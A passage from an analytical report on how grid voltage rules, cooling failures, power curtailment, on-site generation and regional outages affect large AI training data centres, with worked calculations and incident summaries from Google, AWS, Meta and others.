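Choukse and colleagues therefore recommend combining rack storage for the regular swings with GPU controls for starts and stops. Nvidia's newer GB300 racks cap power, store energy and deliberately burn power, according to Nvidia's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI*. Microsoft steadies GPU power demand at Fairwater Atlanta with extra workloads, GPU power limits and on-site energy storage, although the GPUs have no UPS.

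The engineers propose a last-resort system that monitors the whole data centre for dangerous oscillations. It would first slow the GPUs down and, if that failed, disconnect some of them. Disconnecting GPUs would stop the run unless the training software could continue without them.

Training could also become less synchronous. If groups of GPUs exchanged data at different times, as the learners in Google DeepMind's Decoupled DiLoCo can, their peaks and troughs in power draw would partly cancel out. Choukse and colleagues caution that earlier asynchronous methods produced less accurate models. DeepMind has so far avoided this problem only in small models.

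### Rules for staying connected

Until recently, few American utilities set rules for how data centres should respond to a voltage dip. In 2025, Zahedi and colleagues compared the rules of seven utilities and grid operators and found that most did not specify how deep or long a dip a data centre must tolerate. Without reliable information about a site, planners have to assume the worst. According to Savalia, the guidance in Texas is to assume that the site will disconnect if the voltage falls below 75% of normal for 20 milliseconds, and that it won't reconnect before the simulation ends.

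The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates the interstate grid, ordered NERC on 16 July 2026 to submit common standards for data centres and similar users by 31 December. The order came six days before the largest Virginia event. In its *Order Directing the North American Electric Reliability Corporation to File Reliability Standard(s)* (2026), FERC said voluntary timelines did not give enough certainty. NERC must also submit a plan for the next set of standards by 1 March 2027.

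The first standards would apply to sites of at least 50 MW that connect to the grid at 100 kilovolts or more (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). Every site in the table of the largest AI data centres is far larger than 50 MW. NERC submitted its proposal in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

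These first standards mainly cover the terms on which a site joins the grid and the technical data planners need to predict its behaviour. They will not require data centres to stay connected during a dip. Wharton expects minimum ride-through requirements to become part of a NERC standard in 2027. A NERC working group has recommended using the Texas rule as a baseline, according to Texas RE's *Large Load Risk*.

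Regional rules are developing faster. *PJM LCL Ride-through Requirements* (Egan and Choi, 2026) presents PJM's September draft alongside the rules of other operators and utilities.

| Operator or utility | What a data centre must do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ERCOT (Texas) | Return to over 90% of its previous power within 2 seconds of the voltage recovering | In force since August 2026 |
| PJM | The same | September 2026 draft |
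| MISO (mainly the Midwest) | The same, but within 1 second | Draft |
| Dominion (Virginia) | Stay connected through at least six reclosing attempts of 50 to 70 milliseconds each | Utility requirement |
| AEP (several states) | Stay connected through at least two consecutive periods of abnormal voltage | Utility requirement |

Dominion's requirement closely matches the six dips of July 2024. A battery UPS that takes over briefly and then returns the computers to the grid might meet the two-second limit. A flywheel system that waits for staff to reconnect it would miss the limit, as would a system that counts dips and has already moved the site to backup power.

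The limit is harder to meet in a hall without a UPS, because if a dip crashed the training job, the GPUs could not resume normal work within two seconds. The operator would have to keep the chips running through the dip, probably with stored energy, or quickly burn power on useless calculations. If operators keep the chips running, training runs will also benefit from a rule meant to protect the grid.

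Savalia explains that staying connected, as the rules require, lets a disturbance reach further into the building than current designs allow. Some sites need only new settings, but others need new firmware or design changes that could take years, and some existing equipment can't comply at all.

Rules for returning to the grid could also lengthen a restart. Southern Company, a utility group in the Southeast, lets large users raise their demand by at most 20 MW per minute in normal operation. Fairwater Atlanta has 636 MW of computing equipment. If a utility applied that limit after an outage, a site that size would need about 32 minutes to return to full power, three times as long as Meta's full restart.

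Many existing sites will have more time or won't have to comply. The Texas rule exempts data centres that were operating by 14 November 2025, along with some that had signed connection agreements before then. It also delays full enforcement for some moderate dips until 2028. Under PJM's September draft, some sites that were already operating or under construction would have until at least November 2027 to comply, but PJM could demand compliance within 90 days from any existing site that was making the grid unstable. PJM filed its proposal with FERC on 16 November 2026.

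## How heat is removed, and what happens when cooling stops

A rack of 72 GPUs can draw about 120 kilowatts (kW) and give off as much heat as 80 household heaters of 1.5 kW each. If a power fault stops the cooling while batteries keep the computers running, the heat builds up in the equipment.

### From the chip to the outdoor air

Coolant warms up as it flows through narrow channels inside each chip's metal plate, called a cold plate. It then returns to a coolant distribution unit, which contains pumps and a heat exchanger. There the heat passes through thin metal walls into the facility loop, the building's water circuit. Separating the two liquids keeps dirt out of the channels and limits how much liquid can leak into a rack.

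A dry cooler blows outdoor air over pipes of warm water, so it cannot cool the water below the air temperature. A cooling tower lets some of the water evaporate, which removes more heat but uses up water. A chiller works like a refrigerator and can cool the water below the outdoor temperature, but it uses much more electricity. The buildings at Abilene recirculate their water in a closed loop and evaporate none of it, according to Husch Blackwell, a law firm that advised the site's developer, Crusoe.

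Older halls have no cold plates, and fans simply blow cool air through the servers. To see why this fails for dense racks, take the heat that a flow can remove:

P = F × C × ΔT

where F is the volume flowing past each second, C is the energy needed to warm one unit of that volume by 1 °C, and ΔT is how much it warms on the way through. C is about 3,500 times as large for water as for air. If the coolant may warm by 10 °C, a 120-kW rack needs 2.9 litres of water a second or about 10 cubic metres of air. Pushed through the front of a rack, that much air would have to move at nearly 8 metres per second, and faster still in the gaps between components.

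### How fast a rack overheats

Suppose that a 120-kW rack holds 50 litres of water and that no heat can leave it. Warming a kilogram of water by 1 °C takes 4,186 joules, so the temperature rises by

120,000 / (50 × 4,186) ≈ 0.57 °C per second

The water warms by 20 °C in about 35 seconds if the chips keep running at full power, all their heat goes into the water, and the water keeps circulating and mixes evenly. The time depends heavily on these assumptions.

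| Change to the calculation | Time to warm by 20 °C |
|---|---|
| None | 35 seconds |
| 300 kg of metal in the rack warms along with the water | 56 seconds |
| The chips slow to half power | 70 seconds |
| The water also mixes with 1,000 litres from the facility loop | 12 minutes |

The last row is closest to a failure of the chillers alone, in which the pumps keep circulating water around the building. Some operators add tanks of cold water to gain more time.

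If the rack's own flow stops, the margin is much smaller, because most of the 50 litres is stuck in pipes away from the chips. A 1,200-watt chip on half a kilogram of copper, with 50 millilitres of water in its cold plate, would warm by about 3 °C per second.

An air-cooled hall usually warms far more slowly. When cooling failed in a hall that Google used in the Netherlands in July 2026, the temperature took just over two hours to reach 44 °C (Google Cloud incident report, 2026). If the hall started at 24 °C, it took more than 200 times as long to warm as the rack in the example did.

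The air contributes little to this delay. If a 10-kW rack heated only the 20 cubic metres of air around it, that air would warm by 20 °C in less than a minute. Most of the heat must have gone into metal, walls, floors and any water left in the pipes. Some machines had also already shut down, which reduced the heat being produced. A liquid-cooled hall has walls and floors too, but it may produce ten times as much heat in the same space, and water rather than room air cools its chips.

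### Slowing the chips, then shutting them down

Accelerators measure their own temperature. Above one threshold, a chip lowers its clock speed, which reduces its power use. If it keeps warming and reaches a higher threshold, it switches off. Facility software or staff can also shut down whole rows before the chips reach that point. Because a synchronous run goes at the pace of its slowest chip, a cooling problem may first appear as slower training.

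Shutting down protects the hardware because a chip without power produces no heat. The run loses time but perhaps little work. Fast storage could write a checkpoint the size of Beam's in about four seconds, so even 35 seconds could be enough to save one, but the software would have to react to the first alarm.

If a training run waits until the room is hot before saving, the storage it needs may already be down. In the Netherlands, six storage clusters shut themselves down because of the heat almost an hour before the hall crossed its safe limit. Three minutes into a cooling incident in November 2026, the GPU rental company CoreWeave reported storage disruption and said it had switched off some computing capacity to reduce heat, according to outages.live's *CoreWeave* (2026), which reproduces the company's status updates.

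Google's two most detailed incident reports support the view that overheating mainly causes delays. In the Netherlands incident, all six storage clusters were working again within six and a half hours, and every affected customer server in one service restarted healthy.

The other report concerns London on 19 July 2022, when the temperature in eastern England reached 40.3 °C, then a national record. SiliconANGLE's *Google and Oracle suffer outages in UK from record-breaking heatwave* (2022) reported that both companies shut down some services to prevent damage. At Google, several redundant cooling systems failed at once. Engineers first switched off 42% of the region's preemptible machines, which customers rent cheaply because Google may reclaim them. Three and a half hours after the first alert, they powered down the affected data centre.

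Google Cloud's *Multiple Cloud products experiencing elevated error rates, latencies or service unavailability* (2022) reports that repairing the cooling took another 4 hours and 8 minutes and restoring the services took 14 hours and 15 minutes after that, so most of the outage was spent restarting. A training site might restart faster because it has fewer separate services to restore than a cloud region. But its storage and network must still be running before any job can start, and nobody has published how long a frontier cluster takes to restart.

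Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had a similar failure in May 2026. Rising temperatures in one data centre in northern Virginia caused some hardware to lose power, according to AWS status updates in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). Additional cooling began to come online a couple of hours after the first reports of trouble, according to The Next Web's *AWS was hit by overheating in northern Virginia*, but CRN's *AWS Confirms Data Center Outage Caused By ‘Thermal Event’* reports that some services were still not working normally the next morning.

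### Power faults that stop the cooling

The failure in the Netherlands began with a three-millisecond voltage drop. It knocked out the controller for the chillers, so the pumps stopped and did not restart. The chillers still had power but shut down because no water was flowing through them. The second cooling system was out of service for construction work. Staff restarted the pumps by switching them to manual control, and cooling returned after 4 hours and 41 minutes. Google counts 14 hours and 55 minutes of service interruptions, although a separate power failure in one row of machines contributed to these. Technicians have since connected the controllers to a portable UPS.

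At Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State, a cooling outage began when a component in a UPS blew. All the chillers and water pumps shut down, and the computers overheated until staff began switching them off, according to slides from Brookhaven National Laboratory (2025), which list the reason the pumps stopped as an open question. A power failure also degraded the cooling at a Google data centre in Frankfurt in October 2024. Google shut down part of the zone to avoid heat damage, and the incident lasted more than seven and a half hours, according to Google Cloud's *Multiple GCP services impacted in the europe-west3-c zone* (2024).

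In these halls, people had enough time to intervene. In a dense liquid-cooled hall, the pumps would need backup power that takes over almost immediately, because diesel generators take several seconds to start and chillers can take minutes to return to full output. A run's own power swings also wear out cooling equipment early, as Malik reported for Bloomberg.

### Leaks and freezing

Some cooling faults damage equipment. Coolant that leaks onto live electronics can cause a short circuit or corrosion. Water expands when it freezes and can split a pipe or the coil of a dry cooler, which then leaks once the ice thaws. To prevent this, operators add glycol, an antifreeze, or drain the parts exposed to the weather. Heat from the computers keeps the water warm while they are running, so an outage on a cold night can create a risk of freezing.

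A leak can stop computers without touching them, because a cooling loop that has lost its liquid can't carry heat away. *Elon Musk’s SpaceXAI suffers chemical spill at Mississippi AI data center* (Haslam, 2026) reports that between 5,000 and 6,000 gallons (19,000 to 23,000 litres) of propylene glycol escaped from a SpaceXAI site in Southaven, Mississippi, in November 2026 and reached a drainage ditch. That would fill about 380 to 450 racks at 50 litres each. The liquid can be replaced, so the length of an outage from lost coolant depends mostly on how long it takes to find and repair the leak.

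The cold-weather failure most relevant to frontier training happened at Abilene in early 2026. Buildings there went offline for days after winter weather affected some of the liquid-cooling machinery, according to unnamed people cited in a Bloomberg report, *Crusoe Pushed Aside at Wyoming AI Project After Google Concerns* (Torrence, Lim and colleagues, 2026). The report doesn't specify whether anything froze or broke.

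Oracle and Crusoe have not publicly confirmed the outage. Oracle called news coverage of Abilene in March "false and incorrect", but the statements quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed* dealt with leases and construction schedules, not cooling. The same article reports that "several" buildings were affected, though only two were then in operation. If both stopped, about 206 MW of computing equipment was idle, a quarter of what the site has now. The two buildings were running both training and inference, but neither account identifies a training run that the outage interrupted.

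CyrusOne confirmed a cooling failure at its data centre in Aurora, Illinois, which hosts the markets of the derivatives exchange CME. In late November 2025, staff and contractors preparing for a freeze did not follow the standard procedure for draining the cooling towers, and the cooling system became overloaded. CME said the first attempts at repair made matters worse and caused several chillers to fail. Trading in products from gold to interest rates stopped for more than ten hours, according to Bloomberg's *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (2025), although the building never lost power.

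Carrier Management (2025) reports that the site was about 20 years old and did not automate some critical functions. A new AI site might therefore have caught the mistake sooner. CME did not switch to its backup site near New York, because the information it had suggested the outage would be short. A developer deciding whether to move a training run would also have to guess how long an outage will last.

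### Heat waves and water limits

Hot weather reduces the capacity of outdoor cooling equipment. A dry cooler removes heat roughly in proportion to how much hotter the water is than the air. If the water arrives at 50 °C, the difference is 20 °C on a 30 °C day but only 10 °C on a 40 °C day, so the same cooler removes half as much heat. Designers therefore size the cooler for the hottest day they expect, or add chillers. If the weather is hotter than they planned for, the operator has to slow the chips.

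This need not delay a training run much. A site that had to cut its computing by 10% for six hours on each of 20 hot days would lose the equivalent of 12 hours at full speed, or 0.14% of the year. The loss is much larger if equipment fails under the strain, as it did in London.

Old facilities have fared worst. The 2022 heat wave also brought down both data centres of Guy's and St Thomas', a London hospital trust with 371 legacy IT systems. DatacenterDynamics put the cost at £1.4 million and reported that the official review found the failure was probably preventable. In June 2026, chillers at a hospital data centre in Portsmouth failed during record heat, and the hospital had to postpone some appointments, according to ServerNews' *Британская больница Queen Alexandra объявила о критическом инциденте* (2026).

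*The summer heat is hitting data centers hard* (Hale, 2026) reports that more than half of the world's data centre capacity is at risk from rising temperatures, heat waves, drought or water stress. That figure covers data centres of every kind and measures how much capacity is exposed to these conditions, not how much will go offline.

Water shortages mostly threaten sites that use evaporative cooling. Crusoe says that large data centres of this kind can use more than five million gallons (19 million litres) a day, while a 200-MW site with its closed-loop design uses about 910,000 gallons a year. Crusoe benefits from this comparison, and the sites may not be the same size, but the difference is too large for size alone to explain. Closed loops make a site less dependent on water but more dependent on outdoor temperature. Droughts usually develop over weeks or months, which gives an operator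 time to move work or arrange another water supply, so they are more likely to affect where developers build than to interrupt a run.

### Cooling's share of lost training time

Meta attributed two of the 678 interruptions in its 32,000-GPU job, or 0.3%, to system cooling. The job lost 3–5% of its time to all causes. If the two cooling interruptions were of average length, the job lost about 0.01% of its time to cooling, or roughly one hour in a year. ByteDance's figure of 13% for maintenance tickets that concerned the facility or its environment isn't comparable with this estimate, because it counts tickets instead of lost time.

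Meta's job ran for only about ten weeks, too short a time to show how often a whole building loses its cooling. One outage as long as Google's in London would stop training for 18 hours, and one of three days, which would fit the reports from Abilene, would stop it for 72. If a run otherwise lost 4% of its time, or 350 hours a year, cooling would account for about 5% of its total lost time in the first case and 17% in the second. In a year without such an outage, cooling probably accounts for less than 1% of lost training time, but no developer has published enough to show how common such years are.

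## How power shortages limit running sites and delay new ones

A power shortage can force the operator of a running site to curtail it, which means cutting its use of grid power under orders or an agreement. Curtailment usually lasts for hours, and a training run can wait it out. A shortage can also leave a site under construction without enough power to start, which can delay it for months or years.

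### How a curtailment order reaches a data centre

Grid operators must match supply and demand at every moment. When reserves run low, usually in extreme heat or cold, they work through a list of emergency measures. PJM first runs the available power plants, pays customers who have offered to use less when prices are high, and stops some exports to other regions. If reserves are still too low, it calls on customers who agreed in advance to cut their demand in an emergency. Later it can lower the grid's voltage slightly. The last step is load shedding, in which utilities disconnect customers who never agreed to it.

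An order for a data centre to use less grid power normally comes from the local utility, acting on the grid operator's instructions. A site with enough backup generators can often comply by switching to them, without shutting down any computers. Many of the largest AI sites do not have enough, and permits often limit how long diesel generators may run.

### PJM's plan and FERC's objections

PJM pays power plants years in advance to be available when it needs them. Power Magazine's *PJM Widens Response to Data Center Load as Capacity Shortfalls Deepen* reports that the auction for the year starting in June 2028 fell 6,831 MW short of its target, and the auction for the year before fell 6,623 MW short. The latest gap is nearly 5% of what PJM wanted to buy. The target allows for a shortage that cuts customers off about once in ten years, so missing it makes emergencies more likely but does not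 leave the grid 6,831 MW short on an ordinary day.

PJM's board announced its response in July 2026. *Board Decisional Letter on Critical Issue Fast Path* (Conboy, 2026) set out four measures: a registry of large users, a one-time auction for new supply, a new kind of curtailment, and payments to curtailed users. The curtailment rule would have applied from June 2027 to new users of at least 50 MW that did not bring enough new generating capacity to cover their demand. They would have had to cut back before PJM called on the customers who had volunteered for emergency reductions.

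PJM's *Interim Resource Adequacy Service Proposal* (2026) would have left states and utilities to decide which sites to curtail, and let data centres switch to backup generators. It did not specify how many hours of curtailment sites could face. A PJM official said the rule would create a reserve of demand that operators could cut when conditions required it, but would not have to use. A developer could avoid the rule by paying for new capacity, which generally had to stay in PJM's auctions for ten years. If a developer did not, PJM planned to stop buying capacity to cover its demand from June 2029, so each such site would have increased the shortfall that curtailment had to cover.

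FERC rejected most of PJM's plan on 9 October. It found that the plan intruded on states' powers and might be discriminatory, according to *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026). Data centres mostly buy their power at retail, which states regulate, and FERC objected that PJM's rules would "dictate which retail customers taking retail service will be curtailed". *FERC Told PJM You Cannot Curtail Your Way Out of a Shortage* (Gayed, 2026), from an investor newsletter, reports that FERC kept only the registry and the 50-MW definition of a large user. The decision leaves the question of curtailment largely to the states, according to *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (SEJ, 2026).

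Amazon's New Carlisle site and Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio are both in PJM's region. The rejected rule would not have covered their existing capacity, because it applied only to users entering service after 1 June 2027. For now, how early either site would have to cut back depends on its contracts and on state and utility rules.

### Texas's law on large users

In June 2025, the governor of Texas signed Senate Bill 6, a curtailment law that combines compulsory cuts with a voluntary programme for users of 75 MW or more, Utility Dive reported.

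The compulsory cuts apply during load shedding. They cover non-critical users that connect to the high-voltage grid after 31 December 2025, according to Butler Snow's *Texas Legislature Adopts New Law Regarding Large Load Interconnection and Operation*. With some exceptions, utilities must have the equipment and procedures to curtail such a user before connecting it. OpenAI's Abilene site was already running computers in 2025, so the part connected by then appears to fall outside this rule.

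A House version of the Texas bill also lets ERCOT, the state's grid operator, act earlier. Once ERCOT has used nearly all the reserves it can buy on the market, it may have utilities order large users to start their backup generators or cut their demand. The bill requires "reasonable notice" but does not specify how much.

Users in the voluntary programme get at least 24 hours' notice and must then keep their power use reduced for the whole emergency, according to Foley & Lardner's *Senate Bill 6 Positions Texas to Better Manage Large Electrical Loads*. Users that already cut back when prices rise cannot join, presumably because the state would be paying for a reduction it would get anyway.

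Some developers have tried to limit their exposure by building next to an existing power plant. Three companies argued that Texas should be able to curtail such a data centre by no more than the amount of power it takes away from the grid. ERCOT replied that a developer could then pair a huge data centre with a token generator and make most of its demand impossible to curtail. The Texas utility regulator sided with ERCOT on 24 July 2026, according to White & Case.

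### What curtailment costs a training run

A year has 8,760 hours, so a site that has to shut down completely for 100 of them loses

100 / 8,760 = 1.1% of the year

before any time spent restarting. That extra time depends on how often the site has to stop. Suppose the run saves a checkpoint before each cut and needs an hour to get back to full speed, slightly longer than Reflection's typical restart.

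| Pattern of curtailment | Hours lost | Share of the year |
|---|---|---|
| One cut of 100 hours | 101 | 1.2% |
| 25 cuts of 4 hours | 125 | 1.4% |
| 100 cuts of 1 hour | 200 | 2.3% |

Even the largest of these losses is smaller than the 3–5% that Meta's job on 32,000 GPUs lost to ordinary interruptions. Advance notice makes little difference, because fast storage could save a checkpoint like Beam's within seconds. Even if all 25 four-hour cuts came without warning and each destroyed half an hour of work, the run would lose only another 12.5 hours, or 0.14% of the year.

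A site that agrees to be flexible could plausibly face 100 hours of power cuts a year. *Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris et al., 2025) estimates that American grids could supply 76 gigawatts of new demand without new power plants if the new users accepted cuts in about 85 hours of an average year. Most of those cuts would be partial, so the users would lose only 0.25% of the energy they would otherwise consume, equivalent to about 22 hours of complete shutdown. The study did not model local transmission limits, which could make some sites much harder to supply.

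A severe emergency can last longer than a typical cut. During the winter storm of February 2021, Texas shed load for about 70 hours. A training site without generators that lost its grid supply for that long would lose 0.8% of the year, plus the time to restart. Its cooling equipment might also freeze.

### Clusters that reduce their power on request

A data centre can help a strained grid by cutting its power use without shutting down. In a 2025 field test in Phoenix, Arizona, software from Emerald AI cut the power consumption of a 256-GPU cluster by 25% for three hours while demand on the local grid was high. The software sorted jobs by how much delay each could tolerate and slowed or paused the most flexible ones first. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo et al., 2025) reports that the jobs stayed within their set limits on slowdown.

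The cut reduced the cluster's energy use by at most about what it would use in 45 minutes at full power. But the test ran many separate jobs on well under a megawatt, so it shows little about a site that devotes hundreds of megawatts to one synchronous run. Such a run has no low-priority jobs to pause. The operator could instead lower the power limit on every GPU by the same amount, which would lengthen each step but avoid a restart.

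Google has put this kind of flexibility into contracts. In August 2025, it announced agreements with Indiana Michigan Power and the Tennessee Valley Authority to reduce the power it uses for machine learning when their grids are under strain. It had already cut its machine learning power use for a Nebraska utility during three events in 2024.

Developers accept such terms mainly to get connected sooner. In December 2025, FERC ordered PJM to offer several new services for data centres beside power plants. One is an interim, interruptible service that lasts until the upgrades needed for a permanent supply are finished, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Addresses Arguments on Rehearing and Requires Additional PJM Tariff Revisions* (2026). Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM* notes that a customer could otherwise have to wait for all of those upgrades.

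Under another option, grid service remains interruptible. The data centre gets grid power only when the lines have room and there is no emergency, and it needs equipment that automatically limits how much it draws. In return, it pays no charge for generating capacity, according to JD Supra's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads*.

Developers who need a site quickly have good reason to accept power interruptions in exchange for opening sooner. A site that opens six months early gains 4,380 hours of operation. At 100 hours of full curtailment a year, it would take almost 44 years to lose that much.

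### Waiting for new supply

Electricity demand is growing faster than developers can build power plants. PJM expects its peak demand to rise by about 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, with roughly 30 of that from data centres. According to Gayed, only 525 megawatts of new generation and upgrades to existing plants cleared PJM's latest capacity auction.

Far more supply is planned. PJM accepted 715 projects, totaling 201.5 gigawatts, into its latest round of connection studies, which should take one to two years. Developers have also signed connection agreements for 51 gigawatts, but PJM says many of those projects are stalled or slowed by problems such as state permitting and equipment shortages. Even a well-funded project takes years. In October 2026, Google agreed to buy the output of 890 megawatts of upgrades at Constellation's nuclear plants, the first of which should be ready by 2028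 and the last by the end of 2032.

PJM had hoped to close the gap with a one-time auction offering contracts of up to 15 years. It planned to take offers from 30 September, but postponed the auction after FERC approved only part of the plan (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'*). FERC's main concern was who would pay. Gayed reports that FERC suspended the plan until 28 February 2027.

By November the auction had shrunk. *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026) reports that analysts at the investment bank Jefferies thought PJM might buy as little as 630 MW, down from an initial target of about 6,800 MW, because utilities had lowered their demand forecasts for large users. A revision that large within a few months suggests that the official shortfall depends heavily on which planned data centres the utilities count.

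Texas has the same problem on a larger scale. ERCOT told the state regulator that it had more than 233 gigawatts of pending requests from large users, nearly three times the state's peak demand in 2023. Many of these projects will never be built. Since 2023, state law has required ERCOT to include prospective users in its forecasts without fully vetting each one, according to Inside Climate News' *Texas Grid Operators and Regulators Iron Out New Rules for Data Centers*. Senate Bill 6 is meant to discourage speculative requests by charging at least $100,000 for a connection study and requiring developers to prove they control the site. Developers must also disclose any similar project in Texas that might replace the one under study.

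Speculative requests can delay serious projects, because planners have to study both. In June 2026, FERC ordered regional grid operators to justify their rules for connecting large users or propose new ones, according to White & Case. PJM responded in November with a plan to study new power plants and new large users in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). In Texas, if a data centre will share a site with an existing power plant, ERCOT has 120 days to study the arrangement and the regulator then has 60 days to decide, according to the Texas Secretary of State. The developer therefore can't count on approval for about six months.

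A moratorium on new data centres would lengthen these waits. If it applied only to new permits or connections, it would delay future sites without affecting those already running.

### Generating power on site

Developers mainly get around a slow grid connection by generating power on site, usually from gas. They will pay a lot for this because idle computing equipment loses value quickly, as a rough calculation shows. Epoch AI estimates that the servers and networks for a gigawatt of computing equipment cost about $26 billion. If they last five years, they lose about $1.3 billion in value every three months. Running the site at full power for a year, including cooling, takes about 12 billion kilowatt-hours, which would cost $1.2 billion at a grid price of 10 cents each. If on-site power cost twice as much, the extra expense for a whole year would be slightly less than the value lost by leaving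 the equipment idle for three months.

But a site that leaves the grid has to provide its own spare capacity. Suppose it needs ten turbines to run at full power and that each is available 95% of the time, independently of the others. If it installed only ten, all of them would be available 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). With 12 installed, at least ten would be available 98% of the time, and with 13, 99.7%. When the site is one turbine short, it has to cut its power by a tenth, which slows the run but doesn't have to stop it.

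A grid spreads the cost of spare power plants over millions of customers. It also absorbs some of the rapid swings in a training run's demand, which a few on-site turbines would otherwise have to handle alone or with batteries. Many sites therefore keep a grid connection as well, which creates a problem for the grid operator. FERC worried that large users beside a power plant would draw power from PJM's system whenever the plant failed.

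Spare turbines do not help if the fuel runs out, and all the gas generators at a site may depend on the same pipeline. Gas supplies and the grid can also fail together. After the 2021 storm in Texas and neighbouring states, a joint inquiry by FERC and NERC attributed nearly a third of the unplanned power-plant failures to fuel problems, mostly shortages of natural gas. Cold had frozen equipment at gas wells, and power cuts had stopped some of the machinery that produces and moves the gas.

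Pipeline problems can also delay a site that has not yet opened. In September 2026, Bloomberg reported that Oracle had sent a force majeure notice to the developer of Project Jupiter, a data centre campus in New Mexico. Such a notice invokes a contract clause that excuses a party from its obligations when events outside its control interfere. The campus is meant to have 2.45 gigawatts of power, more than any AI site now running, and to rely on fuel cells that turn gas into electricity. *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the campus's gas supply has run into difficulties.

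The notice would let Oracle delay its payments if the campus missed its 2028 target, but it does not show that the project is late. Oracle said that Jupiter was still on schedule, and Blue Owl, whose subsidiary is building it, said its financial commitments had not changed. Both had reasons to reassure investors, since Oracle's shares fell by more than 3% that day. The notice suggests that Oracle saw a serious risk of delay, but it is weaker evidence of how long a delay might be.

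The pipeline that feeds Colossus 2 accidentally released 219 tonnes of natural gas in 20 minutes after its safety systems lost air pressure, according to *Pipeline feeding xAI’s Colossus 2 data center vents 219 tonnes* (Ferreira, 5 December 2026). It is unclear whether the release affected computing at the site.

The 219 tonnes of lost gas was a small amount for a site this large. Burning it would release about 3,000 megawatt-hours of heat. A power plant that turned 40% of this into electricity could run Colossus 2's computing equipment at full power for about an hour. An accident like this would affect a training run mainly if it cut the flow of gas for longer than the site's batteries, other generators and grid connection could cover.

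### Whether power has slowed the growth of AI computing

Power shortages have constrained individual companies. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in late 2025 that the company might have chips in storage that it could not plug in because it lacked powered buildings for them. But total capacity has kept growing fast. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the computing capacity of the world's AI chips had doubled about every seven months since 2022. New Carlisle's IT power grew by a factor of 2.6 in the 13 months to late November 2026.

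These figures show that developers have found enough power to keep expanding capacity exponentially, though it might have grown even faster with unlimited power. *Is Almost Everyone Wrong About America's AI Power Problem?* (Epoch AI, 2025) argues that they can keep doing so, largely because electricity is a small part of the cost of AI computing and developers can afford expensive sources.

Developers can also get more computing from the same power by replacing old chips with more efficient ones. Abilene, which uses Nvidia's recent chips, has about 1,240 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power, compared with about 790 at New Carlisle, which uses Amazon's Trainium2. Replacing chips can therefore expand a site's computing capacity by half or more without a larger grid connection, if its cooling and electrical equipment suit the new machines.

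The effect of a general delay is easy to calculate. If the record for a single site kept doubling every ten months, as it has since mid-2024, but every new site opened six months late, the record on any given date would be

1 − 2^(−6/10) = 34%

lower than without the delay. It would reach each level six months later than planned but would continue to double at the same rate. Power would slow the growth rate itself only if the delays kept getting longer.

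That may still happen. The first of PJM's two capacity shortfalls covers the year starting in June 2027, so the rapid growth so far came before PJM expects to be short of capacity. PJM warns in its five-year strategy that strain on the grid may increase through 2031 even if the AI industry does worse than expected, because so many data centres are already under construction.

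## What happens when a whole site or region is lost

After most power and cooling failures, the chips still work, so the run resumes in the same building once power or cooling returns. A fire, flood or war can put the building out of use for months, and the run can then continue only at another site.

### Regions and availability zones

Cloud companies group their data centres into regions, such as northern Virginia or Bahrain. AWS divides each region into availability zones, each made up of one or more data centres with their own power supply, cooling and network connections. According to AWS's *Availability Zones*, the zones in a region can be up to 100 km apart, so that a single fire, flood or power cut should not affect more than one. They are still close enough for messages between them to take less than 10 milliseconds, which lets them keep identical copies of data.

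A web service that runs in several zones at once can survive losing one, because any copy can answer any request. If one of three zones fails, the other two share its traffic. Each then handles half of all requests instead of a third, which works as long as each had a third of its capacity free. The storage service S3 also spreads data over several zones and recovers automatically from losing one, according to AWS's *Regional services*.

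Operators can't protect a training run this way at a reasonable cost. Its accelerators all work on a single calculation, so a backup would have to be a second cluster of the same size, idle until the first one failed. Splitting one cluster between zones is also hard, because the GPUs within a replica exchange data constantly. AWS's *Placement strategies for your placement groups* specifies that a "cluster placement group", which keeps closely connected machines together, cannot span zones. AWS is also more likely to lack capacity for machines that customers try to add to a group later.

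Zones are more useful for protecting a run's checkpoints. A checkpoint stored across several zones survives the loss of the building where the run took place.

### A software outage in northern Virginia

Availability zones have separate power and cooling, but they share some software. A fault in that software caused a major outage in AWS's northern Virginia region, beginning late on 19 October 2025, Pacific time. The domain name system (DNS), which computers use to look up internet addresses, lost its entry for DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services rely on.

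AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that three copies of one program, each in a different zone, kept the database's addresses up to date. One copy was running unusually late and installed an old list of addresses. Another copy then deleted that list because it was out of date. This left the database with no address, and engineers had to repair the record by hand. Running the copies in separate zones did not prevent the failure, because the fault was in how they worked together.

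Engineers restored the address in less than three hours, but the region took 14 and a half hours to recover. The system that manages AWS's servers had lost contact with many of them. When it tried to reconnect, the backlog was so large that attempts timed out and went back into the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this, so its engineers limited new requests and restarted parts of the system.

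Servers that were already running stayed healthy throughout, so a training run in the region could have continued until it needed a new machine. At the failure rate of Meta's more recent job, a run on 1,000 GPUs would have had about a 16% chance of a failure during the 14 hours when new servers were hard to start, and a run on 16,000 GPUs would have had a 93% chance. Warm spares would have covered most such failures. Even a run that stopped at the start of that period would have lost only about 14 hours, plus the time to restart.

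### A fire in Daejeon

A fire can do far more lasting damage. On 26 September 2025, one broke out at a data centre in Daejeon where South Korea's National Information Resources Service hosts government computer systems. Contractors were moving ageing lithium-ion batteries off the server floor as a precaution when one battery pack went into thermal runaway, a reaction that produces more and more heat. Uptime Institute's *South Korea data center fire sparks a stark reminder* (2025) reports that the fire burned for almost a day.

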